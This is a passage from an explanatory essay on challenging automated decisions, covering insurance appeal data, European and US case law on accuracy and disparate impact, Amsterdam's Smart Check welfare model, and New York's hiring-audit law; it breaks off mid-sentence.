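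Official bodies don't always look for such patterns. *The Moving Frontier* (2026) describes how complaint bodies often dismiss reports of discrimination as isolated grievances. In response, the National Justice Project, an Australian legal service, has built online tools that help people write complaints. The tools also collect these complaints as evidence.

### How often do people appeal, and win?

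US health insurance has unusually good data on appeals. Medicare Advantage is the privately run version of Medicare, the public insurance for older and some disabled Americans. Its insurers often require *prior authorization*, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before giving certain treatments. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) counts 4.1 million requests that insurers denied in full or in part. The table compares these with requests under traditional Medicare, which the government runs, in the latest year with comparable appeals data.

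| | Medicare Advantage, 2024 | Traditional Medicare, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Requests denied | 7.7% | 27.6% |
| Denials appealed | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| Appeals that overturned the denial | 80.7% | 28.7% |

Patients and doctors appealed about 470,000 Medicare Advantage denials, and about 380,000 of those appeals at least partly succeeded. About 3.6 million other denials stood because nobody appealed. The 80% success rate may not apply to them, because patients and doctors probably appeal the cases they expect to win. But if even one in ten was a mistake, another 360,000 requests were wrongly denied.

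KFF notes that a successful appeal doesn't always mean the insurer judged badly, since the original request may have lacked documents. In that case, the appeal succeeded because it gave the insurer new facts. The share of appeals that succeeded ranged from 51% at Kaiser to 95.5% at Centene. These figures don't separate automated denials from human ones, so they are evidence about appeals in general. They also come from a field where a reviewer can examine the patient's current condition, whereas Nora's reviewer would have to predict the future.

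Landau and colleagues sensibly suggest that agencies treat a high rate of challenges as a warning that a system is flawed. But a low rate doesn't show that a system is sound, because roughly nine in ten denials go unchallenged.

### Cost, secrecy and gaming

A bank can train 100 models once and run each new applicant's file through all of them. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, tested how many models are needed. On the COMPAS data, 500 retrained models disagreed about 48% of people. An exhaustive search that found over two million models raised this only to 52%. Those models were small decision trees, which take little computing power to train. Retraining a very large model 500 times would take far more.

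The bank's choice of models is a more serious problem. In one experiment, Frohnapfel and colleagues invented data in which half the people's outcomes were pure chance, so equally good models should have split evenly on them. Models trained on identical records mostly agreed about these people anyway. Only 200 models, each trained on a different random sample of the records, showed much more disagreement. A bank that wanted to look consistent could therefore retrain on the same data every time. It could also count models as "equally good" only if their accuracy was nearly the same. Frohnapfel and colleagues used a looser definition in their main experiments, accepting models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) discusses ways to bring conflicting models closer together. If the bank used them, Nora would have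 less disagreement to point to, whether or not her own score had improved.

Companies also say that access to their models would expose trade secrets. This is a fair worry about what-if access, because someone with enough queries could copy the model, but a small number of queries reveals much less. Telling Nora that 40 of 100 models approved her reveals almost nothing about the models. Landau and colleagues would forbid government contractors to use trade secrecy to block challenges. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a right to contest a decision is meaningless without such evidence, and they think EU data protection law may already entitle people to it. They question whether a company that can't provide it should be automating the decision.

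Gaming is harder to answer, because applicants who expect to default have as much reason as Nora to say that they moved for work, and what-if access could teach them which answers to give. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies settings in which a lender's rule changes how people behave and the lender sees outcomes only for those it accepts. Nora can produce her contracts, which are hard to fake, but people often have no documents to support a true explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume that both sides want the right answer. They leave open who should supply the evidence or settle the dispute when one side doesn't.

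### Leaving ethics out

Freiesleben and colleagues accept that holding the bank to its own standards has a drawback. If past discrimination has shaped the data, a decision can be warranted by the facts and still be objectionable, and none of their three kinds of evidence would overturn it.

The model wasn't given the fact that Ben doesn't have trait A, which would cut his score from 18% to 10% and reverse his refusal. If a decision should rest on all the available evidence, he should be able to submit this fact. But the same principle would have the bank refuse the 20 applicants with trait A in the other postcode, whom it approved at 12% and whose true risk is 20%. The bank deleted the trait to avoid treating people this way.

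## What does the law let people challenge?

A bank has to act on Nora's argument that her risk of default is 12%, or Ben's that his is 10%, only if a law requires it to. In Europe, the law most likely to do so is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which obliges organisations to keep personal data accurate. It also entitles people to see the data an organisation holds about them and to have mistakes corrected. If a risk score counts as personal data, and a score that is too high counts as inaccurate, Nora could demand a lower one. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, bear on whether she can. Both concern the 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced, which had almost the same accuracy rule.

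### An asylum file and a failed exam

In the Netherlands, the official who handled an application for a residence permit wrote an internal note, called the minute, with the applicant's details and a legal analysis of why the applicant did or didn't qualify. Until July 2009 the immigration service gave applicants the minute on request. It stopped because the requests took too much time, applicants often misread the analysis, and officials had begun to leave their discussions out of it. Three applicants then went to court. The service had refused YS a permit. It had granted permits to M and S without giving reasons, and M's minute might have explained why M didn't qualify as a refugee.

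In *YS v Minister voor Immigratie, Integratie en Asiel* (2014), the CJEU held that an applicant's name, nationality and religion are personal data, but that the legal analysis of the application is not, because it is information about how officials applied the law to the applicant. People have a right to see their personal data so that they can check and correct it, and the court held that an applicant can't check a legal analysis for accuracy in that way. The Dutch authorities therefore had to supply only a full summary of the personal data.

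In 2009, Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed an open-book exam for the fourth time. After an unsuccessful appeal, he asked the examining body for all the data it held about him. It sent 17 documents but withheld his marked script. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the CJEU interpreted personal data more broadly than in the Dutch case, including opinions and assessments, so both his answers and the examiner's comments qualified.

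But the right to correct them was narrow. A candidate can't correct wrong answers, because the script records what he knew on the day, including his mistakes. The CJEU gave three examples of errors he could have corrected. Someone might have mixed up two candidates' scripts, part of his script might have gone missing, or the written comments might not match what the examiner thought. None of these would let a candidate argue that the examiner had marked him too harshly.

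Nora's score resembles the examiner's mark. On this reading, she could object if the bank had scored somebody else's file, lost half of hers, or written down 32% when the model produced 23%, but not on the grounds that 23% was too high.

### A right to reasonable inferences

The Oxford researchers Wachter and Mittelstadt call inferences "economy class" personal data in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*. People have some control over the data that go into a decision but very little over how an organisation evaluates those data. The researchers trace this partly to the reasoning of the CJEU's adviser in the Dutch case, who gave the example that a person's weight is a fact but the reasoning used to conclude that the person is obese is not.

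The GDPR also gives people rights when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Under Article 22, they can ask for a human to step in, put their side and contest the decision. Wachter and Mittelstadt expect the right to contest to be "an empty shell" in many cases, because a challenger must show that the decision broke some standard. The GDPR sets standards for handling data but hardly any for judging people. The Dutch applicants could at least appeal under immigration law. A private lender is mostly free to decide whom to lend to, as long as it doesn't break discrimination law or another specific rule.

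Wachter and Mittelstadt therefore propose a new right. It would apply to inferences that invade people's privacy or damage their reputation, and to predictions and opinions that are hard to verify but are used in important decisions. Nora's score would fall into the second group, even if a loan officer made the final decision. Before using such inferences on a large scale, the bank would have to show that its data are an acceptable basis for the inference, that the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision, and that the data and methods are accurate and statistically reliable.

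Germany once had a law like this for credit scoring. Lenders had to use scientifically sound methods and relevant data, and they could not base a prediction on an address alone. If they used an address at all, they had to tell the person. Ben's bank scores people only by postcode, so it would have broken that law even though every postcode was correct.

The person could challenge an inference after a company makes it. If the company wrongly infers that Jessie is not a homeowner, she can send in proof, and the company has good reason to correct the record. But if it infers that Jade will default within five years, nobody can prove that wrong today. Jade could still argue that the data were irrelevant or incomplete, or that the method was unreliable. The company would not have to change its mind, though, because Wachter and Mittelstadt want to leave it free to judge its customers as it sees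 fit. Nora would get a hearing and more information to use in it, but the company could still refuse her the loan.

The duty to show relevance might catch errors that the duty to show reliability would miss. The US care algorithm predicted cost well, so its makers could have passed a reliability test. They would have had more trouble explaining why next year's cost was a good measure of who needed a nurse this year. Neither duty would have done much about the pneumonia model. It was accurate on the hospital's own records, and asthma is plainly relevant to pneumonia. (The legal scholar Aziz Huq has proposed a right to a well-calibrated decision, which would rely on reliability alone.)

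### Does Europe need a new right?

In *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion*, Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) argue from the wording of the GDPR that its accuracy rule already covers opinions and inferences. If they are right, much of this proposal is unnecessary. They split an opinion into the facts it starts from and the framework used to interpret them. Everyone accepts that the facts must be accurate. They argue that an interpretation can be inaccurate too, despite the usual objection that it has no objective reality to match, because people constantly rank interpretations by reliability. A doctor's diagnosis deserves more trust than a layperson's, and a doctor who diagnosed broken ribs by smell would be using an unsound method even if the patient's file were perfect.

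The GDPR requires only enough accuracy for the purpose. Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius would apply the same test to frameworks and ask whether a method is "accurate enough" for what is at stake. Under this test, a politician's accusation in a public debate needn't meet the standard of a medical diagnosis, which also addresses a worry about free speech. In medicine, courts can borrow the standard from negligence law, but for a credit model there may be no standard to borrow. A court would then have to create one, which is close to the gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt criticize.

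Häuselmann and Custers (2024), in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data*, argue that Wachter and Mittelstadt misread the case law. In their view, the right to correct data covers all personal data, including a machine's predictions. They read the two judgments as sensible exceptions for particular purposes, since an exam would be pointless if candidates could change their answers afterwards. They also point out, correctly, that the exam judgment expressly extends the right to the examiner's comments. But the judgment's only example of an error in those comments is a failure to record what the examiner thought, which favours Wachter and Mittelstadt's narrower reading.

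Häuselmann and Custers go on to explain that the right would rarely help Nora, which makes the dispute less important to her. A person who wants data corrected has to supply the correct data, with evidence that others can verify. Nora can do that for a paid-off loan but not for a prediction, because the event hasn't happened yet. Emotions are also hard to verify. If software classifies a woman's face as angry and she says she isn't, neither side can prove what she feels. And people often don't know what a company has inferred about them, because the company treats the inference as a trade secret. In *Deldits* (2025), a later case about the gender recorded for a refugee, the CJEU confirmed that an organisation may ask for whatever evidence is reasonably needed to show an error.

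### More explanation, but no new standard

Since these arguments began, EU law has improved people's access to explanations. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a lender refused a woman a loan after Germany's main credit bureau, SCHUFA, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA told her the score but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the lender had made a decision. The lender, however, didn't know how the score worked. The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily, so the right to contest a decision now covers the score. The court also held that national laws permitting such decisions must require appropriate statistical methods, which is a small step towards Wachter and Mittelstadt's third duty.

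*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The CJEU held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a mathematical formula would not. If the company claimed a trade secret, it would have to show the information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her interest against the company's.

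Nora can therefore find out much more than the Dutch applicants could in 2014. But the kind of statement the court suggested is a counterfactual explanation, and Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such an explanation can't establish that a model is wrong about the person who receives it. She still needs a standard that the score has violated.

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has the same limitation. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, even when a human makes the final decision. It entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Douglas (2025), *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe’s GDPR*. But a person who finds those elements unreasonable needs another rule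 to challenge them.

It is debatable whether people can use Article 86 yet. The Act originally made it apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect and postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so on a literal reading it already applies. A bank could reply that the postponement also covers the rules that define a high-risk system, and that Article 86 cannot apply to these systems until those rules do.

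Douglas doubts that the explanations people receive will be good enough, because methods such as LIME only approximate a complex model. He would allow full automation only with models that people can read, and would ban it for predictions about what people will choose to do, including whether they will repay a car loan. He assumes that readable models are usually less accurate, which wasn't true of the readable pneumonia model. That ban would protect Nora from the computer, but not from a loan officer with the same prejudice about people who move house.

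### What "accurate" means in American law

The Fair Credit Reporting Act, under which Americans dispute their credit reports, requires the bureaus to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". Courts take this to mean that a true entry can count as inaccurate if it is misleading enough to affect a lender's decision, for instance if it lists a debt as unpaid but leaves out that the borrower has a serious dispute over it.

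The error must still be something that a bureau can confirm. In *Mader v. Experian* (2023), a man complained that his report listed a student loan that his bankruptcy had cancelled. A federal appeals court held that the entry wasn't inaccurate under the Act, because an inaccuracy has to be objectively and readily verifiable, and whether the loan had been cancelled depended on an unsettled question of law. This test is very close to the one that Häuselmann and Custers find in European law, and predictions fail both for the same reason. Nora can dispute the car loan in her file, but the Act gives her no comparable way to dispute whether people who move house are likely to default.

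Courts can also review whether government decisions are lawful. Judges ask whether the agency had the authority to act, followed the required steps and had a rational basis for its conclusion, not whether they would have reached the same conclusion themselves. The rational-basis requirement lets people challenge the inference behind a decision, but agencies can easily meet it.

Houston's school district rated teachers with software that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and the vendor kept the formula secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers to go to trial on the claim that they had no fair chance to check their scores for mistakes. He rejected their other claim, that the scores were too unreliable to justify ending someone's job, because such a policy needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which even a crude measure can have. The district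 settled soon afterwards. The teachers had a stronger case on their inability to repeat the calculation than on whether it measured good teaching. Loomis faced a similar division, since he could check his answers but not how they were weighted.

### A Canadian prisoner's risk scores

In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada interpreted a duty of accuracy much more broadly. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving life sentences, objected to five psychological and statistical tools that the prison service used to assess him, in some cases to predict whether he would reoffend. The tools' developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. Ewert argued that nobody knew whether the tools worked for someone like him, and he didn't claim that the service had his record wrong.

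Canadian law requires the prison service to take all reasonable steps to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is as accurate, up to date and complete as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that this includes test results, which can't be accurate if the test doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure. The other two thought the rule was only about keeping good records. The majority found that the service had broken the law, because it had known since 2000 that people doubted the tests' validity for Indigenous prisoners and had kept using them without checking whether they were valid.

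Ewert only had to show that the service had good reason to doubt its tools and hadn't investigated. He did not have to prove that his own scores were wrong or that the tools were biased, and the court made no finding of bias. This puts the work of checking on the organisation that has the records of thousands of prisoners, the only one that could do it. If Nora's bank had the same duty, she could ask whether it had ever checked its model on self-employed people who move for work.

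The court's reasoning is essentially Hallinan and Zuiderveen Borgesius's argument, applied to a different statute. But the court rejected Ewert's constitutional claims and only declared that the service had failed in its duty. The service would have to research the tools and, depending on the results, might have to change them or stop using them. That duty comes from a law about prisons, and a private lender has no such duty.

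### How a disparate-impact claim works

Ewert's complaint concerned a group. The US theory of disparate impact is designed for such complaints because it is based on a practice's effects, regardless of intent. It goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), a case about a power company that required a high-school diploma and test scores for jobs that people could do well without them. In 1991, Congress wrote the theory into Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination. A disparate-impact claim under Title VII has three steps, and claims about housing and credit have followed a similar pattern.

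The claimant first has to identify a specific practice and show that it causes a significant disparity. Ben's bank approves 20 of the 100 applicants with trait A and 80 of the 100 without it. Under a rule of thumb in federal hiring guidelines, a group has probably suffered a disparate impact if its success rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The bank's ratio is 20/80, or one quarter.

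The bank then has to justify the practice. An employer must show that a practice is related to the job and necessary for the business, and a lender would say that it needs to predict who will default. Ben's bank can truthfully point out that people in his postcode default more often. The postcode is in the model because it predicts default, so this step is often the easiest for a company with a well-fitted model, including one that relies on a proxy for the protected trait.

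If the bank succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that another practice would serve the same purpose with less disparity. Predictive multiplicity means that an almost equally accurate model may refuse fewer people with A, but the claimant has to find that model.

Ben is an awkward claimant because the theory was designed to protect people with trait A, which he doesn't have. The bank refused him because most of his neighbours have it. The same change of practice might still help him. Nora has no claim unless people who move for work disproportionately belong to a protected group. A successful claim would change the practice, and everyone would then have to apply under the new one, but it wouldn't show that any particular person would have repaid.

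### The federal government withdraws

Since April 2025, the Trump administration has been removing disparate impact from the federal rules.

| Date | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Executive order | Directs agencies to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible |
| December 2025 | Justice Department rule under Title VI, which covers recipients of federal money | Removes the department's ban on practices with unequal effects |
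| January 2026 | Proposal by the housing department, HUD | Would delete its disparate-impact rules and leave the matter to the courts |
| 9 June 2026 | Justice Department opinion on Title VII | Declares the employment regulations unconstitutional where they impose liability for effects alone |
| 10 June 2026 | Transportation Department rule under Title VI | Limits its rules to intentional discrimination |
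| 1 July 2026 | Labor Department rule under Title VI | Does the same |
| July 2026 | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) credit rule takes effect | Ends disparate-impact liability under the credit regulations |

None of these steps repeals a statute. Title VII still contains the three-step test, and workers can still sue under it, according to the legal site HR Law Watch. Housing claims also have firm support, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows them.

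The changes matter most where the theory rested on regulations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue to enforce the effects rules under Title VI, so only federal agencies could enforce them, and several have now given up that power. The changes also affect credit. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination against applicants but doesn't mention effects, and for decades lenders took the effects test from the regulation that implements the Act. An applicant can still argue that the Act itself forbids unequal effects, but the regulator now disagrees.

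### The case for intent and the case for effects

The main objection in the executive order is that disparate impact all but presumes discrimination wherever groups have different results. Employers and lenders then protect themselves by tracking results by race and adjusting their practices to balance them, which the administration regards as itself discriminatory. According to HR Law Watch's summary, the Justice Department's June opinion turns this into the constitutional argument that liability for effects alone pressures employers to take race into account. Under the opinion, unequal effects may still be evidence that an employer intended to discriminate, but they can't make a practice unlawful by themselves.

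For credit, the CFPB also argued from the text, noting that Congress included language about effects in the employment statute but not in the credit statute. Defenders of the old rule answer that congressional committees had the *Griggs* test in mind when they worked on the credit law in the 1970s, and that the regulation recorded this.

On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts over a new rule. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents them along with the Legal Defense Fund. They object that the rule ends disparate-impact liability, prohibits some lending programmes designed to reduce documented racial disparities, and narrows the ban on discouraging people from applying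 for credit. That ban had stopped lenders from deliberately keeping their branches and advertising out of Black neighbourhoods.

The plaintiffs say the old rule banned only policies that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, so a difference in outcome alone didn't violate it. One of their lawyers says credit discrimination persists in "new and disguised ways" in financial products that use AI. The press release also cites a finding that lenders turned down applicants of colour for mortgages more often than white applicants, regardless of credit score, income and loan size. That gap is a reason to investigate, but it could come from deliberate bias, a proxy or differences between applicants that the study didn't record. The later steps of a disparate-impact claim are meant to distinguish between these causes.

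The government's worry about race-conscious decisions has some basis. A bank can't measure a disparity without knowing which applicants have the protected trait, and a cautious company might well change a sound practice just to avoid a lawsuit. But a company can look for a fairer model and then score every applicant by the same formula, without giving anyone extra points for race. The second and third steps are meant to let a company with a good reason and no better alternative keep its practice.

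A test of intent is difficult to apply to a model because a model has no intent. Nobody at Ben's bank wanted to turn away people with trait A, and the staff even deleted the trait. If unequal effects matter only as evidence of a hidden motive, an honest bank can explain how the model came about and the claim fails, however large the disparity and even if a fairer model was available at no cost. A rule limited to intent therefore removes the legal reason to look for discrimination that arises in this way.

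### The states

State law can fill some of the gap, as it did when Massachusetts reached its settlement with Earnest. New Jersey has gone further by adopting detailed disparate-impact rules, which took effect in late 2025. The Mortgage Bankers Association, which represents lenders, has sued to stop the rules, and its lawyers call them "the most expansive and aggressive disparate-impact regime in the nation" (Lee, 2026, *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules*).

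A lender that operates nationwide now has to satisfy a federal regulator that looks for intent to discriminate and some states that look at discriminatory effects. It may test its models for those effects everywhere, since testing for fifty states takes about as much work as testing for one. Or it may test only where it must, and then an applicant's protection from proxies for protected traits will depend on which state she lives in.

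## Do tests of outcomes catch what checks of inputs miss?

A lender that looks for unequal effects in its model is running an *outcome test*. Such a test compares a system's decisions or predictions, over many cases, with what happened or with how groups fared. The simplest kind compares approval rates across groups. It requires only the decisions and a record of each person's group, but even that record may not exist. Ben's bank deleted trait A from its model, and another bank might never have asked about it.

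Comparing mistakes across groups is harder because it also requires enough true outcomes from every group, and a bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Someone also has to choose what to measure, because the common measures conflict when base rates differ between groups.

The organisation that runs the system usually has most of these data, so it is best placed to run the test, but it may also have the most to lose from the result. Outsiders need its cooperation. Amsterdam cooperated with outsiders to an unusual degree when it built a model to screen welfare applications.

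### Smart Check

Amsterdam's caseworkers pass suspicious welfare applications to investigators, who can ask for bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes unannounced. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports, based on figures from a city adviser, that more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to choose which applications to investigate. The city wanted it to flag fewer people and be right about a larger share of them.

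The city followed most of the published advice on building such a system. Smart Check had 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a readable model like those Caruana and colleagues used for pneumonia. The city's data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte approved the project.

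In March 2022 the Participation Council, a group of welfare recipients and their advocates, told the city to stop, arguing that only about 3% of applications are fraudulent and that screening everyone for fraud was disproportionate. The designers removed some of the inputs the council had objected to, including age, and carried on.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, asked for the project's records in January 2023. The city handed over its code and several versions of the model, but the GDPR barred it from sharing data on individual applicants. According to Lighthouse's *The Limits of Ethical AI*, reporters instead sent tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. This protects applicants' privacy, but readers have to trust the city's numbers. Lighthouse saw no sign that anyone had altered them, though the city could not exactly reproduce some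 of its own earlier results.

### Four measures of one model

The first version of Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations and flagged every application that scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives that version's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality. "Innocent" here means that city staff saw no need to investigate.

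| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| Share of all applicants who were innocent and flagged | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| Share of innocent applicants flagged (false positive rate) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were innocent | 33.33% | 39.60% |

The model appears harsher on non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and on Dutch applicants in the last. Both can be true because the groups' base rates differed. The table implies that staff judged about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating.

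The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. It thought the last row reflected the model's efficiency more than harm to vulnerable groups. But when that burden is equal, innocent people in the two groups can still have different chances of being flagged. If the model had wrongly flagged 15 of every 100 applicants in each group, an innocent non-Dutch applicant would have had a 37% chance of being flagged, and an innocent Dutch applicant 28%.

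On the city's chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city had also tested its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before automating. The caseworkers wrongly flagged women more often than men and Dutch nationals more often than non-Dutch applicants, but their bias was smaller overall.

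An applicant could not have discovered any of this by appealing. If the model had wrongly flagged her, she would have been investigated and cleared. Every fact in her file would have been correct, and she would have had no refusal to appeal against. To see the pattern, she would have needed the results and nationalities of hundreds of other applicants. A procedural check wouldn't have helped her either, because the city had carried out its impact assessments and consultations.

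### Correcting the model

The designers tried to remove the bias by *reweighting*, which means making some training records count for more than others. Suppose the training data contain 100 people with a non-Western nationality, 60 of them worth investigating, and 100 with a Western nationality, 40 of them worth investigating. In each group, the designers count each member of the 60 as five-sixths of a person and each member of the 40 as one and a quarter. People worth investigating then make up half of each group's weighted total, so an input that predicts only by revealing nationality no longer helps the model. The designers need to know people's nationalities to set the weights, but the finished model does not use them as an input.

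It worked on the measure and the groups that the city had chosen. People with Western and non-Western nationalities were now almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. But the gap between men and women remained, and the gap in the share of flagged people who were innocent grew. Full-time parents, already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, became even more so. The city had not looked at parents, and Lighthouse found this only by running its own tests.

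Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned of a similar problem. He argued that reweighting by nationality might reduce the bias against migrants in general while the model still discriminated against migrant women, or those in certain postcodes. Officials were more encouraged by internal tests, in which the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating. According to the city's entry in a public register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model also treated groups more equally than the existing method on almost every sensitive characteristic.

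### The pilot

In the summer of 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences. According to Lighthouse, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and about the same share of its flags as of theirs turned out to be worth investigating. Bias had also returned, but in the opposite direction. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model had passed the city's test for bias by nationality months earlier.

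The training sample helps explain why the model flagged too many people. More than half of the cases in it were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such a sample will overstate most people's risk, as the bank's model did when half of its training records were defaults. Lighthouse concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

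Nobody has established why the bias changed direction. The city admitted that its labels were open to interpretation, so staff in the pilot may have judged applications differently from the staff whose decisions trained the model. The pilot's errors fell on women and Dutch nationals, the groups that caseworkers had wrongly flagged more often. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The people who applied that summer may also have differed from earlier applicants in ways that the inputs didn't capture.

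Some of the change could be chance, so the 22% means little without the number of mistakes it is based on. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 women and 66 men, a gap of about 21%. Even if the model treated men and women alike, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five. If it had wrongly flagged three times as many of each, the percentage gap would be the same, but one at least that large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty.

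The city's own account, on Openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This contradicts Lighthouse on performance, and it is hard to say who is right because reports of the pilot differ. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, in which case the two could not be compared on the same applications, but the Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. The two accounts conflict less on bias, because a 22% gap in a small pilot is worrying but difficult to confirm.

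In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped Smart Check, which had cost the city roughly €500,000, because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination. The pilot's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. Screening went back to the caseworkers. Loek Berkers, one of the model's data scientists, objected that this was also a choice, since the city's own analysis had found the caseworkers biased too. Stopping seems reasonable, given the harm a wrongful investigation can do, but the city held the algorithm to a standard that it did not apply to the caseworkers.

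### A right to a well-calibrated decision

Smart Check's faults concerned the system as a whole, so rights that individuals exercise one at a time are poorly suited to addressing them. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq argues against a general right to have a human decide instead of a machine. He tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. He uses "well-calibrated" to mean more than having scores that match outcomes. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common standards of performance. He adds that courts and lawmakers would still need to work out what due process, privacy and equality require of such a system.

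*When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, published in Psyche, argues for systemic claims, partly because of who appeals. In 2020 the International Baccalaureate cancelled its final exams and estimated the grades of 175,000 students, partly from data about their schools. Suppose such estimates favour rich schools. Well-off families are the most likely to appeal, and some will persuade a fallible human to raise a grade that was already right. Appeals could then increase the number of errors and widen the gap between rich and poor, while the inflated grades at rich schools would stand because nobody there has reason to appeal them.

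Huq also cites research going back to 1954 that found adding human review to even a simple statistical tool tends to increase mistakes. His own example shows the opposite. Michigan's MiDAS system labelled 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent between 2013 and 2015, and about 85% of these labels were false. When people worked with the system, about 44% were false. That is far better than flipping a coin, although Huq calls it not much better. If 5% of claims were fraudulent, 95% of the claims picked by a coin would be honest.

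A systemic review would examine whether the designers had built a tool bound to make many errors, and whether those errors fell mostly on vulnerable people. The designers would have to justify their choices in light of the best available technology. Huq would leave enforcement to mandatory audits or an ombudsman, since individual complaints give a partial and possibly distorted picture. In Amsterdam, an auditor or ombudsman could have asked for the table above without waiting for anyone to appeal.

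A weakness of the proposal is its reliance on industry standards. The care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might easily have met them, because the industry's tests measured only how well such tools predicted cost. An audit also does little for the person affected by a decision. A report that Medicare Advantage insurers denied too many requests would not have got any patient treated, whereas a successful appeal could have. Appeals and audits find different errors, which is a reason to have both.

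### New York's bias audits

New York City was the first place to require outcome tests of commercial hiring systems. Under its Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test the tool every year. They must also publish a summary and notify applicants. The audit compares groups by race and sex using the *impact ratio*, a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, just enough to satisfy the four-fifths rule of thumb.

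The audit measures only how groups fared, and it does not cover age or disability. Auditors do not have to find out whether the people the tool rejected would have done the job well, and the law sets no minimum ratio. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

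For tools that score applicants, the audit reports the share of each group above the median score, whatever cut-off the employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The audit reports an impact ratio of 1, meaning equal rates for both groups. But if the employer interviews only the top 20 scorers, 15 men and 5 women, the impact ratio for interviews is one-third.

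Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which applies only if the tool's output is the sole or weightiest factor in a decision, or can overrule other conclusions. Two companies could therefore use the same tool and only one would need an audit. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and nobody outside the company can tell a violation from an exemption. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

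Employers also have a reason not to publish bad results. Wright and colleagues estimate that ignoring the law could cost a company at most $547,500 a year in fines, while publishing an audit that revealed a disparity could help someone bring a much larger discrimination claim. Published results may therefore look better than those of all the tools in use. In the audits they studied, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8.

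Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined a larger set of 116 audits and found that 53% contained at least one ratio below 0.8. The two figures are compatible because an audit usually reports many ratios, and a single low one is enough to count here. So the audits do bring some disparities to light. But there were serious problems with the data:

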